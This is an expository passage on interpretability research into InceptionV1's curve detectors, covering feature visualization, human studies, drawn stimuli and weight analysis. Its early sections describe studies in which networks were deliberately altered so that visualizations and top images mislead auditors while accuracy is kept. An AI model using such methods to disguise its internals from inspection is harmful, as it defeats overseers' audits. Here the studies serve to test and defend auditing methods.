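The constant k is at least as large as any value that D or F takes. Suppose D is 2, F is 5 and k is 100. On a photograph E is 1, so B is 0, C is 5, and A equals the feather unit's value. On an optimised image E is 0, so B is 2, C is 0, and A equals the donut unit's value. A researcher who visualises A therefore sees a donut, although A responds to feathers in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues built this six-unit circuit into every unit of the last layer, and the network's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.146% to 68.744%. They attributed the small loss to errors by the classifier, which was right on 99.49% of test images.

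They also made the method produce misleading images without using a classifier, in a layer of another network, ResNet-50. They added filters with a bias so negative that no natural image could make them fire. Optimised images drive units far enough beyond the natural range to overcome this bias, so the added filters determined what the images showed. The optimised images for all 512 units in the layer were nearly identical, while the network's accuracy did not change.

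Geirhos and colleagues meant the circuits in these artificial networks as a proof of concept, and conceded that such a scenario may rarely be plausible. Nobody tampered with InceptionV1 before Olah's group studied it, and nothing in its training rewards misleading images. A neuron like 3b:379 is also only a few layers from the pixels, so researchers would probably find any hidden classifier in the weights. The trick with silent filters is somewhat more worrying, because it exploits the gap between optimised and natural activations, which also exists in ordinary networks. It shows that behaviour beyond the natural range of activations need not match behaviour within it.

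### A check on an ordinary network

Geirhos and colleagues then tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They reasoned that if an optimised image of a cat explains how the network handles cats, it should excite much the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. In each layer, they used a rank correlation to compare the activations for three kinds of pairs: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a photograph and an optimised image for the same class. They rescaled the results so that 1 is the similarity of same-class photographs and 0 is that of different-class photographs.

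In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the optimised images scored near 0, meaning that a cat photograph was about as similar to an optimised cat image as to a photograph of a flower or an aeroplane. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualization does not explain how the network processes natural images.

This result comes from an ordinary network, but it concerns images made for the last layer, which the researchers chose because everyone knows which class each of its units should respond to. Mixed3b is among the layers where the match was poor, so an optimised cat evidently doesn't excite early neurons the way a real cat does. It remains unclear whether an image optimised for 3b:379 excites the same neurons in mixed3a as a photographed curve. With so few layers in between, there are fewer different routes by which the two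 could reach the neuron, which is a reason to expect a match but doesn't show that there is one. One could easily adapt the test by comparing the contributions from mixed3a on the optimised image with those on photographs that Cammarata labelled as curves. His group's attribution pictures come close to this, but they don't quantify the similarity.

### What a maximum can tell you

The third criticism is mathematical. Suppose someone knows the highest and lowest values a neuron can take and the images that produce them, and wants to predict its response to a new image. Guessing the midpoint between the two values, which doesn't require the images, is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing the two images can't guarantee a smaller error.

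The proof uses two functions whose input is a single number between 0 and 1. Both have their lowest response, 0, at the left end and their highest, 1, at the right end. One stays at 0 until the input reaches ½ and then climbs to 1. The other climbs to 1 by the time the input reaches ½ and stays there. At ½ the first gives 0 and the second gives 1, so any single guess at the response there is off by at least ½ for one of them. Such a pair exists for any non-constant function, even if the researcher knows that it only ever rises or only ever falls. The researcher also cannot be guaranteed to tell whether a new image's response will be nearer the maximum or the minimum. Among the classes of functions examined, exact prediction for every input was guaranteed only for constant functions and for straight lines with a single input.

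The theorem applies to 3b:379 as much as to any other neuron, and a better optimiser would not get round it. However, it describes the worst case. An optimised image alone cannot rule out strange behaviour elsewhere, but that does not mean the behaviour is strange. The theorem also measures error at the single worst input, while the claim about curves allows for rare exceptions. Most importantly, it assumes that the researcher has seen only the extremes, whereas Cammarata and his co-authors sampled images across the whole range.

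Geirhos and colleagues added that the argument also applies to the photographs that excite a neuron most, since two functions can agree on their top ten inputs and differ elsewhere. The theorem is therefore an equally strong argument against looking only at the top dataset images, and it supports the more laborious method the group used.

They advised using feature visualization to explore rather than to confirm, and always combining it with other methods, including dataset examples. The method's developers had taken a similar position in *Feature Visualization*, which closes by conceding that the technique alone will "never give a completely satisfactory understanding". The disagreement is mostly about how much an optimised image adds to the other evidence.

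Even the combination can fail if someone sets out to deceive. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023), Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues retrained AlexNet, an older image classifier, to keep its outputs the same while pushing the activations of each channel's ten top images to zero. In the fifth convolutional layer, other photographs replaced all of the original top images, and accuracy dropped by less than half a percentage point, to 56.2%. A variant of the attack aimed to put images of a chosen class at the top of every channel. The researchers also devised measures to check whether a channel's old behaviour had simply moved to a neighbouring channel.

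Like the fooling circuit, this attack matters most to an auditor inspecting a network trained by someone who may want to disguise it. It shows that a network can keep its accuracy while its neurons' top images change completely, so accuracy is no evidence that the top images are representative. It doesn't suggest that ordinary training scrambles them.

### Can people use the images?

None of this shows whether people learn anything about a neuron from the images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. For each channel, participants saw images that excited it strongly and images that excited it very little. These were either optimised images made with Olah's method or photographs. Participants then had to say which of two new photographs excited the channel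 strongly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

In the first experiment, ten people were right 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% of the time with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs and answered correctly about 3.7 seconds faster. Without any example images, they did little better than chance. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 72% of the time with optimised images and 91% with photographs. Participants also did better with photographs when they saw only one example image (about 73%, against 65% with optimised images). People who knew about these networks did no better than people who did not. Channels that Olah and his co-authors had singled out as easy to interpret were only slightly easier than randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

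The optimised images carried information, but photographs carried more, and Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline. The test may favour photographs, because the images to be judged were photographs too. The researchers replied that people mostly want to know how networks respond to natural images. Their reply is fair for that purpose, but it doesn't address the claim about causality, since someone could score 92% by noticing that all the examples were clocks and choosing the clock.

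In a further study from the same laboratory, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) examined causality. They started with a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered up. The square was placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more. If optimised images isolate causes, they should help people see which part of the photograph matters.

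Optimised images gave people no clear advantage over other kinds of examples in predicting the effect of a change to a photograph. Across 323 online participants, accuracy was 68% with optimised images, between 66% and 67% with other kinds of examples, including photographs, and 60% with no examples. Simple rules that used no examples, such as choosing the copy in which the main object was still visible, reached 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the public.

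This is evidence against the general claim that optimised images show viewers what causes a unit to activate. It is weaker evidence about the curve detectors, because the study sampled units from the 3×3 and pooling paths, while 3b:379 is in the 5×5 path. A square 90 pixels wide would also cover almost all of the 91-pixel-wide receptive field of a neuron like 3b:379, so it could not separate the rim of a small clock from its numerals. Zimmermann and colleagues noted that the fixed size and shape of the squares limited the test's precision.

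In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the task from Borowski and colleagues in a larger study, collecting more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine networks. Photographs helped participants more than optimised images did for every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1).

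The most important result for the curve detectors came from making the task harder on two of the networks, both versions of ResNet-50. In the easy version, the photographs to be judged had the most extreme activations in ImageNet. In the harder version they came from the 99th percentile, while the example images stayed the same. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs and close to chance when they were optimised images. The researchers checked that the activations formed a single smooth distribution, so the slightly weaker images did not obviously belong to a separate mode of behaviour. Seeing a unit's most extreme images evidently teaches people little about how it responds to images that activate it slightly less. Olah's group tried to fill this gap by sampling images for 3b:379 at every activation level.

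Units also differ widely in how easy they are to understand, which an average does not show. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar each new photograph looks to the examples. Its scores for individual units had a correlation of 0.80 with the human results. They then used it to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest units in GoogLeNet and in ResNet-50, and 236 new participants confirmed the ranking. For GoogLeNet, the program predicted average scores of 99% for the easiest units and 63% for the hardest. Some neurons could therefore be very easy to understand from their images despite the low average scores in the earlier studies, and a curve detector could well be among them.

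## Evidence from drawn curves and rotated images

Cammarata's labels did not show whether 3b:379 fires reliably whenever a curve is present. Photographs are a poor test of this because clear curves are rare in them and nobody has recorded each curve's angle or radius. Olah's group therefore borrowed two methods from visual neuroscience, rotating photographs that excited a neuron and drawing curves whose properties it could set exactly.

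Both methods produce tuning curves. Parker and Newsome (1998), in *Sense and the Single Neuron*, call a neuron tuned if it responds most strongly to one value of a stimulus, or a narrow range of values, and less and less as the stimulus moves away from it. Nerve fibres from the ear are tuned to pitch, and some cells in the visual cortex are tuned to the angle of a line. A neuron that responded strongly to curves at two unrelated angles would not fit the definition.

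### Rotating photographs

In the joint tuning experiment, the group took dataset images that excited one curve detector, rotated them, and recorded how the whole family responded. Each neuron's response followed a roughly bell-shaped curve around its preferred orientation. As the images turned, the original neuron gradually stopped firing and the next one in the family began to fire. Olah and colleagues concluded that the neurons "detect rotated versions of the same thing".

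The original neuron's response fell, but almost any change to the images was likely to lower it, because the group had chosen images that excited that neuron. The rise in the neighbour's response is better evidence, because the group did not choose the images to excite the neighbour.

Rotating a photograph turns everything in it along with the curve. Joint tuning therefore supports the claim that the neurons form a family, but it is weak evidence that the curve causes their responses. It also provides no evidence about radius, which rotation doesn't change.

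### Drawing curves

The group next wrote a program that draws a curve with a given orientation and curvature (how sharply it bends). They showed 3b:379 many such curves and plotted its responses as a heatmap, with orientation on one axis and radius on the other.

The best drawings raised the neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its dataset average. They had much the same orientation and curvature as the neuron's optimised image, although the program that drew them used no information from the optimiser.

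A response of 24 standard deviations is less extraordinary than it sounds, because strong activations of 3b:379 follow an exponential distribution, in which very large multiples of the standard deviation are far more common than in a normal distribution. Drawings also tend to have harder edges than photographs. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, showed 362 simple white shapes to AlexNet and found that the shapes drove a wider range of first-layer responses than photographs did, because the shapes had high-intensity edges. Contrast may therefore account for some of the 24 standard deviations too, but it does not explain why the response depends on the angle and radius of the drawn curve.

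The strong responses on the heatmap form a triangle, narrow where the curves are almost straight and wide where they bend sharply. The neuron tolerates more rotation in a tight curve than in a shallow one because a tight arc of the same length covers a wider range of orientations. An arc turns through an angle (in radians) equal to its length divided by its radius, so an arc 60 pixels long turns through 14 degrees if its radius is 240 pixels, 57 degrees if it is 60, and 115 degrees if it is 30. When the tightest of these arcs rotates by 40 degrees, some part of it still lies at an orientation that excites the neuron. Rotating a full circle has no effect because it contains every orientation.

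The group also tested shapes with and without fill and colour, and reported that neither made much difference to the neurons' responses. The exception is a slightly stronger response to a colour contrast across the curve.

Drawings are the group's best evidence for generality. A researcher can change the radius of a drawn curve and leave everything else alone, whereas in photographs the radius tends to vary with the kind of object. For example, a cup has a smaller rim than a wheel.

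### Angles, corners and straight edges

The neurons tolerate a wide range of radii and respond partly even to straight edges, which raised the possibility that they respond to any shape with the right orientation. Nobody can draw every possible shape, so the group chose one it considered a good test case, two straight lines meeting at an angle.

The heatmap for angles had two thin lines of activation where the heatmap for curves had a filled triangle. Each line marks the drawings in which one arm of the angle runs along the tangent of the neuron's preferred curve. The neuron responded most strongly where the two lines touched, because the whole angle most resembles that curve there. It also responded, more weakly, to angles that faced the other way, where an arm again lined up with the tangent.

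The group then drew a series of shapes that changed in stages from an angle into an arc. Rounder shapes produced stronger best responses, and the space between the two lines gradually filled in to form the triangle. If only orientation mattered, rounding the corner would have made little difference.

In *Clustered functional domains for curves and corners in cortical area V4*, Jiang, Andolina and colleagues (2021) used a similar control on monkeys. They compared smooth curves with pieces of a hexagon and found that curve-selective cells responded only weakly to the hexagon pieces. Such controls are more informative than a blank image or a photograph of grass because they differ from a curve in little except smoothness.

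In "Zoom In", a briefer summary of the drawn stimuli, Olah and colleagues wrote that each neuron responds only to curves close to its own angle, and that neither straight edges nor pointed corners excite it strongly. The detailed results are compatible with this, but the summary depends on the word "strongly", and a reader could easily conclude that lines and corners hardly matter. The heatmaps show a graded response, which is partial for edges, higher for well-placed angles and highest for smooth arcs.

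This matters because straight edges are probably much more common in photographs than clear curves. If, to use invented numbers, an edge excited the neuron a tenth as much as a good curve but occurred twenty times as often, edges would contribute twice as much as curves to the neuron's total output. Weak responses to edges could therefore explain part of the 45% of 3b:379's expected value that came from images without a suitable curve. There is some limit to this effect, since the photographs that left the neuron near zero were mostly of straight lines or contained no arcs.

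### Small changes with large effects

The triangles on the heatmaps break up into thin wisps, where a tiny change in orientation or curvature, sometimes barely visible to a person, moves the activation by several standard deviations. The group concluded that curve detectors are "fragile and non-robust", and reported the same problem in other neuron families as early as conv2d1, the second layer. It expected the problem to be worse for changes to individual pixels, because orientation and curvature are only two of the many ways an image can vary.

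A drop of four standard deviations would reduce the neuron's peak response of 24 by a sixth, but it could nearly eliminate the response to a curve that excites the neuron only moderately. The description "fires for curves at this angle" is therefore true of most drawings in a region of the heatmap, but does not reliably predict the response to any one of them.

Fragility could also explain why the neuron barely fired for some images that Cammarata labelled as curves. The group suspected labelling errors, but some of those images may have contained good curves that fell between the wisps. Drawings could help settle this, because the share of drawn curves, within a chosen range of angles and radii, that fail to excite the neuron would be a direct estimate of how often it misses.

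Neurons in the brain appear to respond more smoothly than those in InceptionV1. In *Tuning Landscapes of the Ventral Stream*, Wang and Ponce (2022) generated images that strongly excited neurons in the visual cortex, varied the images step by step, and found smooth, bell-shaped tuning around the peaks. However, the recordings are noisy, and the noise could hide wisps as fine as those in InceptionV1.

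### Gaps and echoes

To compare whole families of neurons, Cammarata suggested a compact plot called a radial tuning curve, in which orientation runs around a circle and distance from the centre shows how strongly a neuron responds. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies it to vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, and plots the highest activation over all drawn curves at each angle. Taking the maximum makes the plot easy to read, but a neuron that fires for curves of only one radius could look the same as one that fires for curves of many radii, and the wisps no longer appear.

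The gaps in the mixed3b family qualify the conclusion from rotated photographs that it covers the full circle. Whether ten neurons leave gaps depends on how they are spaced and how wide their bumps are. If the response of a neuron with preferred orientation θ₀ is roughly

r(θ) = A · exp(−(θ − θ₀)² / 2σ²)

then A is its peak and σ measures the width of the bump. Ten evenly spaced neurons would be 36 degrees apart. With an invented width of 18 degrees, a curve halfway between two neighbours would excite each of them to 61% of its peak. If one neuron were missing, a curve at its preferred orientation would excite the nearest two to only 14%. A fairly small irregularity in the spacing can thus leave a visible gap.

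The double curve detectors, and the further features that Gorton tested with the same kinds of drawn curves, fill several of the gaps, so the layer carries information about curves at those angles. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, describes the neurons' own coverage as coarse. The gaps in that coverage do not show that InceptionV1 cannot detect some curves.

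InceptionV1 has curve detectors in four consecutive layers, from conv2d2 to mixed4a, and the radial plots show how they change with depth. In conv2d2 the group found two kinds. Some respond to several nested curves of increasing radius, which the group thought might help later neurons tolerate a wide range of radii. Others respond to a line with smaller lines sticking out of it. The conv2d2 neurons and the mixed3a curve detectors have the flaw of also responding weakly to curves 180 degrees from the preferred angle. The group called these weak responses echoes. The mixed3b curve detectors do not have them.

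An echo, a neuron's weaker response to a curve facing the opposite way, is understandable because an arch and a bowl are both horizontal in the middle, so a neuron that relies mostly on short edges will respond partly to both. People seem to have a similar weakness. Looking at a curve for a while distorts how the next one appears, and Bell, Gheorghiu and Kingdom (2009) found that this after-effect was greatest when the two curves had the same orientation, faded as the first was rotated, and rose again when it was upside down.

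Fel and colleagues used drawn curves to measure how a learned group of directions in InceptionV1 responds as a curve turns through a full circle, and split the result into waves. A wave that repeats once per turn accounted for 59% of the variance. A wave that repeats twice per turn, and so has the same value for a curve and its 180-degree rotation, accounted for 18%. A neuron that combined the two could show an echo, meaning a second, lower peak 180 degrees from its preferred angle. For example, cos θ + cos 2θ is 2 at the preferred angle, −1 at 90 degrees and 0 at 180 degrees.

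### High-low frequency detectors

The group used the same approach on the less intuitive high-low frequency detectors, a family of fifteen neurons in mixed3a. Each responds to an area with fine, rapidly repeating detail (high frequency) on one side and smooth or slowly varying detail (low frequency) on the other.

These neurons responded to changes of texture both at the edges of objects and elsewhere. Many of the photographs that excited them showed a textured object in focus against a blurred background, such as a microphone's grille or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. But they also fired for the text of a watermark and for other changes of texture where no object ended, so *High-Low Frequency Detectors* distinguishes them from boundary detectors, which appear in the next layer and also respond to edges and colour contrast.

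To test the frequency-based account, the researchers drew images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. They rotated the pattern and varied the ratio between the two frequencies, since they had no strong view on how large the difference needed to be. This also let them check that the neurons' angle preferences held across ratios. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together they covered the full 360 degrees.

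These drawings contain no objects, so the responses cannot depend on recognising a microphone or a bird, as responses to the photographs could. Later analysis of the weights independently explained how the network builds these neurons from separate detectors for fine and coarse texture.

The drawings varied only angle and frequency ratio, however, so they cannot show how much colour matters. In the optimised images, the fine-textured side appeared only in green and magenta, and the researchers thought this might be because some of the earlier neurons respond slightly to those colours.

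### What drawings can miss

Drawings test only the properties that the researcher thought to vary, so they are poor evidence that a neuron responds to only one feature. If 3b:379 also fired for some unusual texture, its heatmap for curves would look the same. Someone who tested the polysemantic neuron 4e:55 only with drawings of cat faces could plot reasonable tuning curves for the angle and size of the face without learning that the neuron also responds to cars.

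The experiment on AlexNet shows that drawings can also suggest a wrong description of a neuron's main function. The 362 shapes came from earlier studies of V4, a mid-level area of the monkey visual system where many cells respond to the curvature of an object's outline at a particular position. One unit, Conv2-113, seemed to behave like such a cell. A model in which it responded to a sharp point at the upper left of a shape predicted its responses well, with a correlation of 0.78.

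Pospisil and colleagues then moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left. The unit still responded at 87% of its maximum overall, but it now responded most to different shapes, and the correlation with its earlier responses was close to zero. They also looked for the photographs that excited it most among 50,000. These contained lines at one particular angle, and lines or textures running roughly across that angle suppressed the unit. It had responded to the pointed shapes because they had long sides at its preferred angle. Without the shifted shapes and the photographs, a researcher could have reported that the unit detects pointed outlines, citing its responses to 362 stimuli as evidence.

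This kind of error is less likely for the curve detectors, because the group compared curves with angles and edges, which a line detector would respond to. It had also looked at photographs over the whole range of activations. But the example shows why each drawing should not be counted as separate evidence, since hundreds of shapes from one narrow set can all fit the same mistaken interpretation.

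Drawings also become less useful with depth. Pospisil and colleagues picked the ten units in each layer that most resembled V4 cells and compared each unit's responses to its best photograph and its best shape. In AlexNet's second to fourth layers, the photograph produced about twice the response. In the last layer it produced more than eight times the response, presumably because those units also need colour, texture and other properties of whole objects. A plain outline would not be enough for a neuron that detects dog heads.

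Wang and Ponce treat each tuning curve as a slice through a high-dimensional landscape in which each point is an image and the height is the neuron's response. The group's heatmap is a two-dimensional slice near one peak, so it can show the shape of that peak in detail but not whether there is another elsewhere.

### What the group took from neuroscience

Neuroscientists have argued for decades over whether to study vision with drawings or photographs. Rust and Movshon (2005) defended drawings in *In praise of artifice*. The properties of natural images are correlated in ways that nobody fully understands, so a researcher who finds that certain photographs excite a cell cannot easily tell which property is responsible. Clocks posed the same difficulty for 3b:379. Opponents replied that simple stimuli cannot reveal everything a cell does in natural scenes.

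Research on V1, the first visual area of the cortex, gives some support to the opponents. V1 cells are known for responding to lines at particular angles, but Tang (2019) reported in *Zooming In on Neural Circuits in Macaque Visual Cortex* that a large percentage of them respond to more complex patterns. A researcher who showed them only bars could have classified many as plain orientation detectors. One remedy is to show a wider range of drawings. *Complexity and diversity in sparse code priors improve receptive field characterization* describes 9,500 black-and-white images that researchers made by rotating and scaling 138 basic designs, to test whether V1 cells respond to more than orientation.

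Olah made early versions of the tuning curves and heatmaps in mid-2018, before Brian Wandell advised the group in 2019. Wandell's advice therefore probably did more to change how much the group relied on them than to introduce the idea. Olah and colleagues wrote that the advice had made their work much stronger, and thanked neuroscientists for "sharing hard-won lessons about methodological weaknesses".

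They also judged that their seven arguments together seemed to meet the standards of evidence used in neuroscience, as they understood them. The comparison is fair, but those standards are fairly low for an artificial network. A neuroscientist has limited time with each cell, and the cell's response to the same stimulus varies slightly. InceptionV1 always responds the same way to the same image, and a researcher can test it on millions of images and read all its weights.

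Rust and Movshon wanted researchers to develop an account of a cell with drawings and then test it by predicting the cell's responses to natural images. This test would be easier in a network than in a brain. For 3b:379, it would mean measuring the angle and radius of curves in new photographs, reading the expected activations off the heatmap, and comparing them with the real ones. Cammarata's labels are a coarse version of this test, with four categories instead of a predicted number. A numerical prediction would show how much of the neuron's behaviour on photographs angle and radius explain, and the wisps suggest that a good part would remain unexplained.

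## Evidence from the weights

Tests with drawn curves can miss a neuron's second function, because someone has to think of each drawing first. The weights give more complete evidence, since an image can activate a neuron only through them. 3b:379 receives a 5×5 grid of weights from each of the 256 neurons in mixed3a, for a total of 6,400 weights, and a researcher can list them all. Olah's group argued that a person can read the larger ones as a method for detecting curves.

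To interpret a neuron's weights, a reader has to know what the earlier neurons detect. Researchers often looked at the weights of a network's first layer but not at those of later layers because, as Olah explained in his talk, the first layer's inputs are pixel colours and its weights need no further explanation. For later layers, the Circuits group labelled each neuron with its optimised image. A wrong label in mixed3a therefore leads to a wrong account of 3b:379, however carefully someone reads the weights.

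### A curve made of smaller curves

The curve detectors in mixed3b get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, mixed3a. Olah and colleagues illustrated this with an early curve detector in mixed3a and a full curve detector in mixed3b that have the same orientation. The 5×5 grid of weights connecting them is strongly positive along the curve that the later neuron prefers and zero or slightly negative around it.

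Suppose the preferred curve is an arch. The early detector fires for short, arch-like stretches of line. A stretch on the arc of positive weights raises the later neuron's value, and a stretch elsewhere has no effect or lowers it a little. The value is therefore largest when short stretches line up along the whole arch.

Other pairs of neurons fit the same explanation. An early detector with a slightly different orientation often has stronger weights on the side of the arch that it matches better. Early detectors for the opposite orientation, here a bowl, have negative weights all along the arch.

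These negative weights may explain why the curve detectors in mixed3b have no echoes, although those in mixed3a do. Take one point on the arc, with invented numbers. The early arch detector has a weight of 10 there and the early bowl detector a weight of −10. Each gives 1 for its own kind of curve and 0.3 for the opposite kind, which is its echo. The contributions to the full arch detector are then

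piece of arch: 10 × 1 − 10 × 0.3 = 7

piece of bowl: 10 × 0.3 − 10 × 1 = −7

Without the negative weight, the piece of bowl would contribute +3, and the later neuron would have the same echo. The negative weights also fit what the group saw in photographs, where curves facing the wrong way lowered 3b:379's activation more than images with no curve did. The group found that pattern without using the weights, so the two results support each other.

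*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) also uses the network's weights to suggest an explanation for combing, the slight preference of curve detectors for small lines perpendicular to the curve. A curve detector has to distinguish a curve from a texture of parallel lines, and it seems to do this partly through weak negative weights for lines that run alongside the curve. Positive weights for perpendicular lines could have a similar effect. Lines in one direction tend to suppress detectors for the perpendicular direction, so a texture of parallel lines could switch off neurons that would otherwise raise the curve detector's value. If those neurons contribute 3, switching them off can lower that value only by 3, because a ReLU never outputs less than zero. A direct negative weight has no such limit. On this account, one of several in the article, combing is a by-product of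 a convenient way to build curve detectors.

### What the reading leaves out

The 5×5 grids are not the weights that the network stores, but the product of the weights on either side of the bottleneck:

W(Δx, Δy, i, j) = Σₖ R(i, k) · V(Δx, Δy, k, j)

R(i, k) is the weight from neuron i to bottleneck channel k, and V is the weight from that channel to the later neuron j. The product leaves out the ReLU that the network applies to each bottleneck channel.

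Multiplying weights through a bottleneck can mislead because it ignores the ReLU. In an invented example, a bottleneck channel adds evidence for a bowl and subtracts evidence for fur, and an arch detector gives that channel a weight of −10. The multiplied weights are −10 for the bowl and +10 for fur, so they predict that a fur value of 2 with no bowl raises the arch detector by 20. With the ReLU, the channel's value is max(0, 0 − 2) = 0, so fur alone contributes nothing. Fur can cancel the inhibition from a bowl, but it cannot make the detector fire. Someone relying on the multiplied weights would wrongly conclude that the detector has a second function. They could also miss a real second function wherever the ReLU changes which inputs matter.

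The account of the curve detectors also leaves out a long tail of small weights to other features. Olah and colleagues saw nothing in the weights that suggested a second cause of firing, but said they did not understand what many of the smaller ones do. Whether the tail matters depends on how its contributions add up. Suppose 1,000 small weights each contribute either 1 or −1 on a given image. If the signs are unrelated, the total is usually around 30 in either direction, which a strong response from the main circuit would easily outweigh. But if some unusual texture excited mainly the neurons with positive small weights, the total could reach several hundred.

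Looking at the weights one at a time does not rule this out. A researcher could test it by setting the small weights to zero in stages and measuring how closely the neuron's responses to photographs match the originals. If the responses barely changed, the large weights would explain the neuron's ordinary behaviour, although the small weights might matter for a rare texture that the photographs don't include.

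### Weights that rotate

If the arc in one 5×5 grid were an accident, the other curve detectors would have no reason to share it. Their grids do contain the same arc, turned to match each neuron's preferred orientation. Olah's group called such a circuit equivariant. In mathematics, a function f is equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as transforming its output:

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

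For an idealised family of ten evenly spaced curve detectors, x is the image, f(x) is the list of ten activations, and g is a turn of 36 degrees. Turning the image should shift each activation to the next neuron in the list. The joint tuning experiment tested this property of the activations. For it to hold, neurons with the same relative orientation should have the same weights, apart from the rotation of the grid:

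W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

where T turns both neurons by the same angle. Some researchers design networks that enforce this rule. InceptionV1's designers did not, and Olah and colleagues found that training had produced it approximately anyway.

Their clearest example uses four curve detectors, each rotated 90 degrees from the next. Each receives positive weights from the early curve detector with the same orientation and negative weights from the one with the opposite orientation, so the weights rotate with the neuron. However, the group chose these four for their clean weights and even spacing, to make the pattern easy to see. The example is good evidence that the pattern exists, but it doesn't show that every pair in the family follows it as neatly. The group warned that a researcher who studies one neuron and assumes the rest are the same could miss another neuron's slightly different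 connections or a small exception.

The group also trained a network, loosely modelled on InceptionV1, in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to be invariant to rotation. The network had "abysmal" accuracy because nobody had tuned it, but its version of mixed3b contained curve detectors. It also had detectors for object boundaries, sharp bumps and fur that parts in a particular direction, all resembling families in InceptionV1. The group counted this as a successful prediction. The rotated copies are weak evidence because the design guaranteed them. The network's learning curves and boundaries as the patterns to copy is more informative, although the researchers judged the resemblance by looking at the neurons.

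### Separating fine from coarse texture

The high-low frequency detectors were a harder test of weight reading because the group had no explanation beforehand for how a network might build them. A neuron that responds to fine texture on the left and smooth texture on the right could become directional in at least two ways. It could combine earlier neurons that already respond to a change of texture in that direction, or it could combine neurons that respond to fine or coarse texture in any direction, with a different spatial arrangement for each detector.

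*High-Low Frequency Detectors* settled the question by examining the weights from conv2d2 to 3a:110, one of the fifteen detectors. Most of the contributing neurons excited it from one side of the window and inhibited it from the other. They fell into two groups with opposite patterns, one for generally fine textures and the other for generally coarse ones. The same two groups fed all fifteen detectors, and only the spatial patterns differed. The second explanation had predicted this arrangement.

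To check that the groups were real, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that approximates a table of numbers as the sum of a few simple patterns. In their version, each pattern, called a factor, combines a list of earlier neurons, with a membership value for each, and a map of where in the window the group excites or inhibits the later neuron. Membership values cannot be negative, but the map can contain either sign. Take three earlier neurons with these invented weights:

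| Earlier neuron | Weight on the left | Weight on the right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −4 |
| B | 2 | −2 |
| C | −3 | 3 |

One factor with the map (4, −4) reproduces A with a membership of 1 and B with a membership of 0.5. C would need a membership of −0.75 to fit the same map, which isn't allowed in this method, so C goes into a second factor with the map (−3, 3).

The rule thus guarantees that neurons with opposite spatial patterns end up in separate factors, but not that the neurons in a factor detect anything in common. When the researchers optimised an image for each factor, one image showed fine texture and the other coarse texture. They then drew textures of a single frequency, with wavelengths from the full width of the image down to a tenth of it, and rotated them. Rotation had little effect on either factor's response. One factor responded to high frequencies and the other to low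 ones, consistent with their labels.

The maps for the low-frequency and high-frequency factors were nearly mirror images. The low-frequency factor excited a detector on the side where the detector prefers smooth texture and inhibited it on the other side, and the high-frequency factor did the reverse. The researchers acknowledged that InceptionV1's bottleneck may have made the factors unusually clean, because it already forces the weights through a few channels, but they found similar factors in networks without one. They also applied the method to connections from conv2d1, two layers back, by leaving out the ReLUs in between. They called the result "not a great approximation" of the network's behaviour, but a reasonable guide to how an earlier neuron would influence a later one.

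One exception was 2:181, a neuron in conv2d2. It already responds to a contrast between textures, so the researchers expected it to contribute its own sense of direction to 3a:70, with positive weights in a stripe down the middle of the window. Instead, the weights looked like those of an ordinary fine-texture neuron, perhaps with a slight positive bias overall. The researchers suggested that 2:181 might respond more strongly to fine texture. The exception shows that they had a definite expectation that the weights could contradict.

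### Where the outputs go

The weights from a neuron to the next layer give a different kind of evidence. The neurons in mixed4a that take input from the curve detectors include detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. For a circle detector, the weights should favour an arch at the top of the window, a bowl at the bottom, and the matching curves at the sides. The group found such circuits at several scales, with small curves forming small circles in mixed3a and larger curves forming larger circles in mixed4a. Reversing the arrangement gives what they called evolute detectors, which respond to curves that bend away from the centre.

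The way later neurons use 3b:379 is evidence about whether it responds only to curves, because they receive its activation whatever caused it. If 3b:379 fired as readily for fur as for curves, a circle detector that relied on it would tend to fire for fur too, unless other weights corrected the error. If it detected clocks, it would be hard to explain why spiral detectors use it. But the argument does not rule out a rare second function, which would do little harm to a circle detector. It also depends on labeling the later neurons correctly, just as reading the inputs depends on labeling the earlier ones correctly.

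The later neurons connected to the high-low frequency detectors help explain how such an odd feature might be useful to the network. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* ranked the neurons of mixed3b by the L2 norm of their weights to the family, and eight of the top 20 help detect boundaries. One of them, 3b:345, detects vertical boundaries between objects, and also uses edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. A change from sharp to blurred texture is a sensible extra cue because it often marks where an object ends.

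The boundary detectors were mostly insensitive to which side had the fine texture, and 3b:345 receives strong positive weights from detectors for fine texture on either side. This makes sense because an object can be sharp against a blurred background or blurred against a sharp one. The negative weights in 3b:314, a double boundary detector, also helped by marking directions along which the object should continue without a break.

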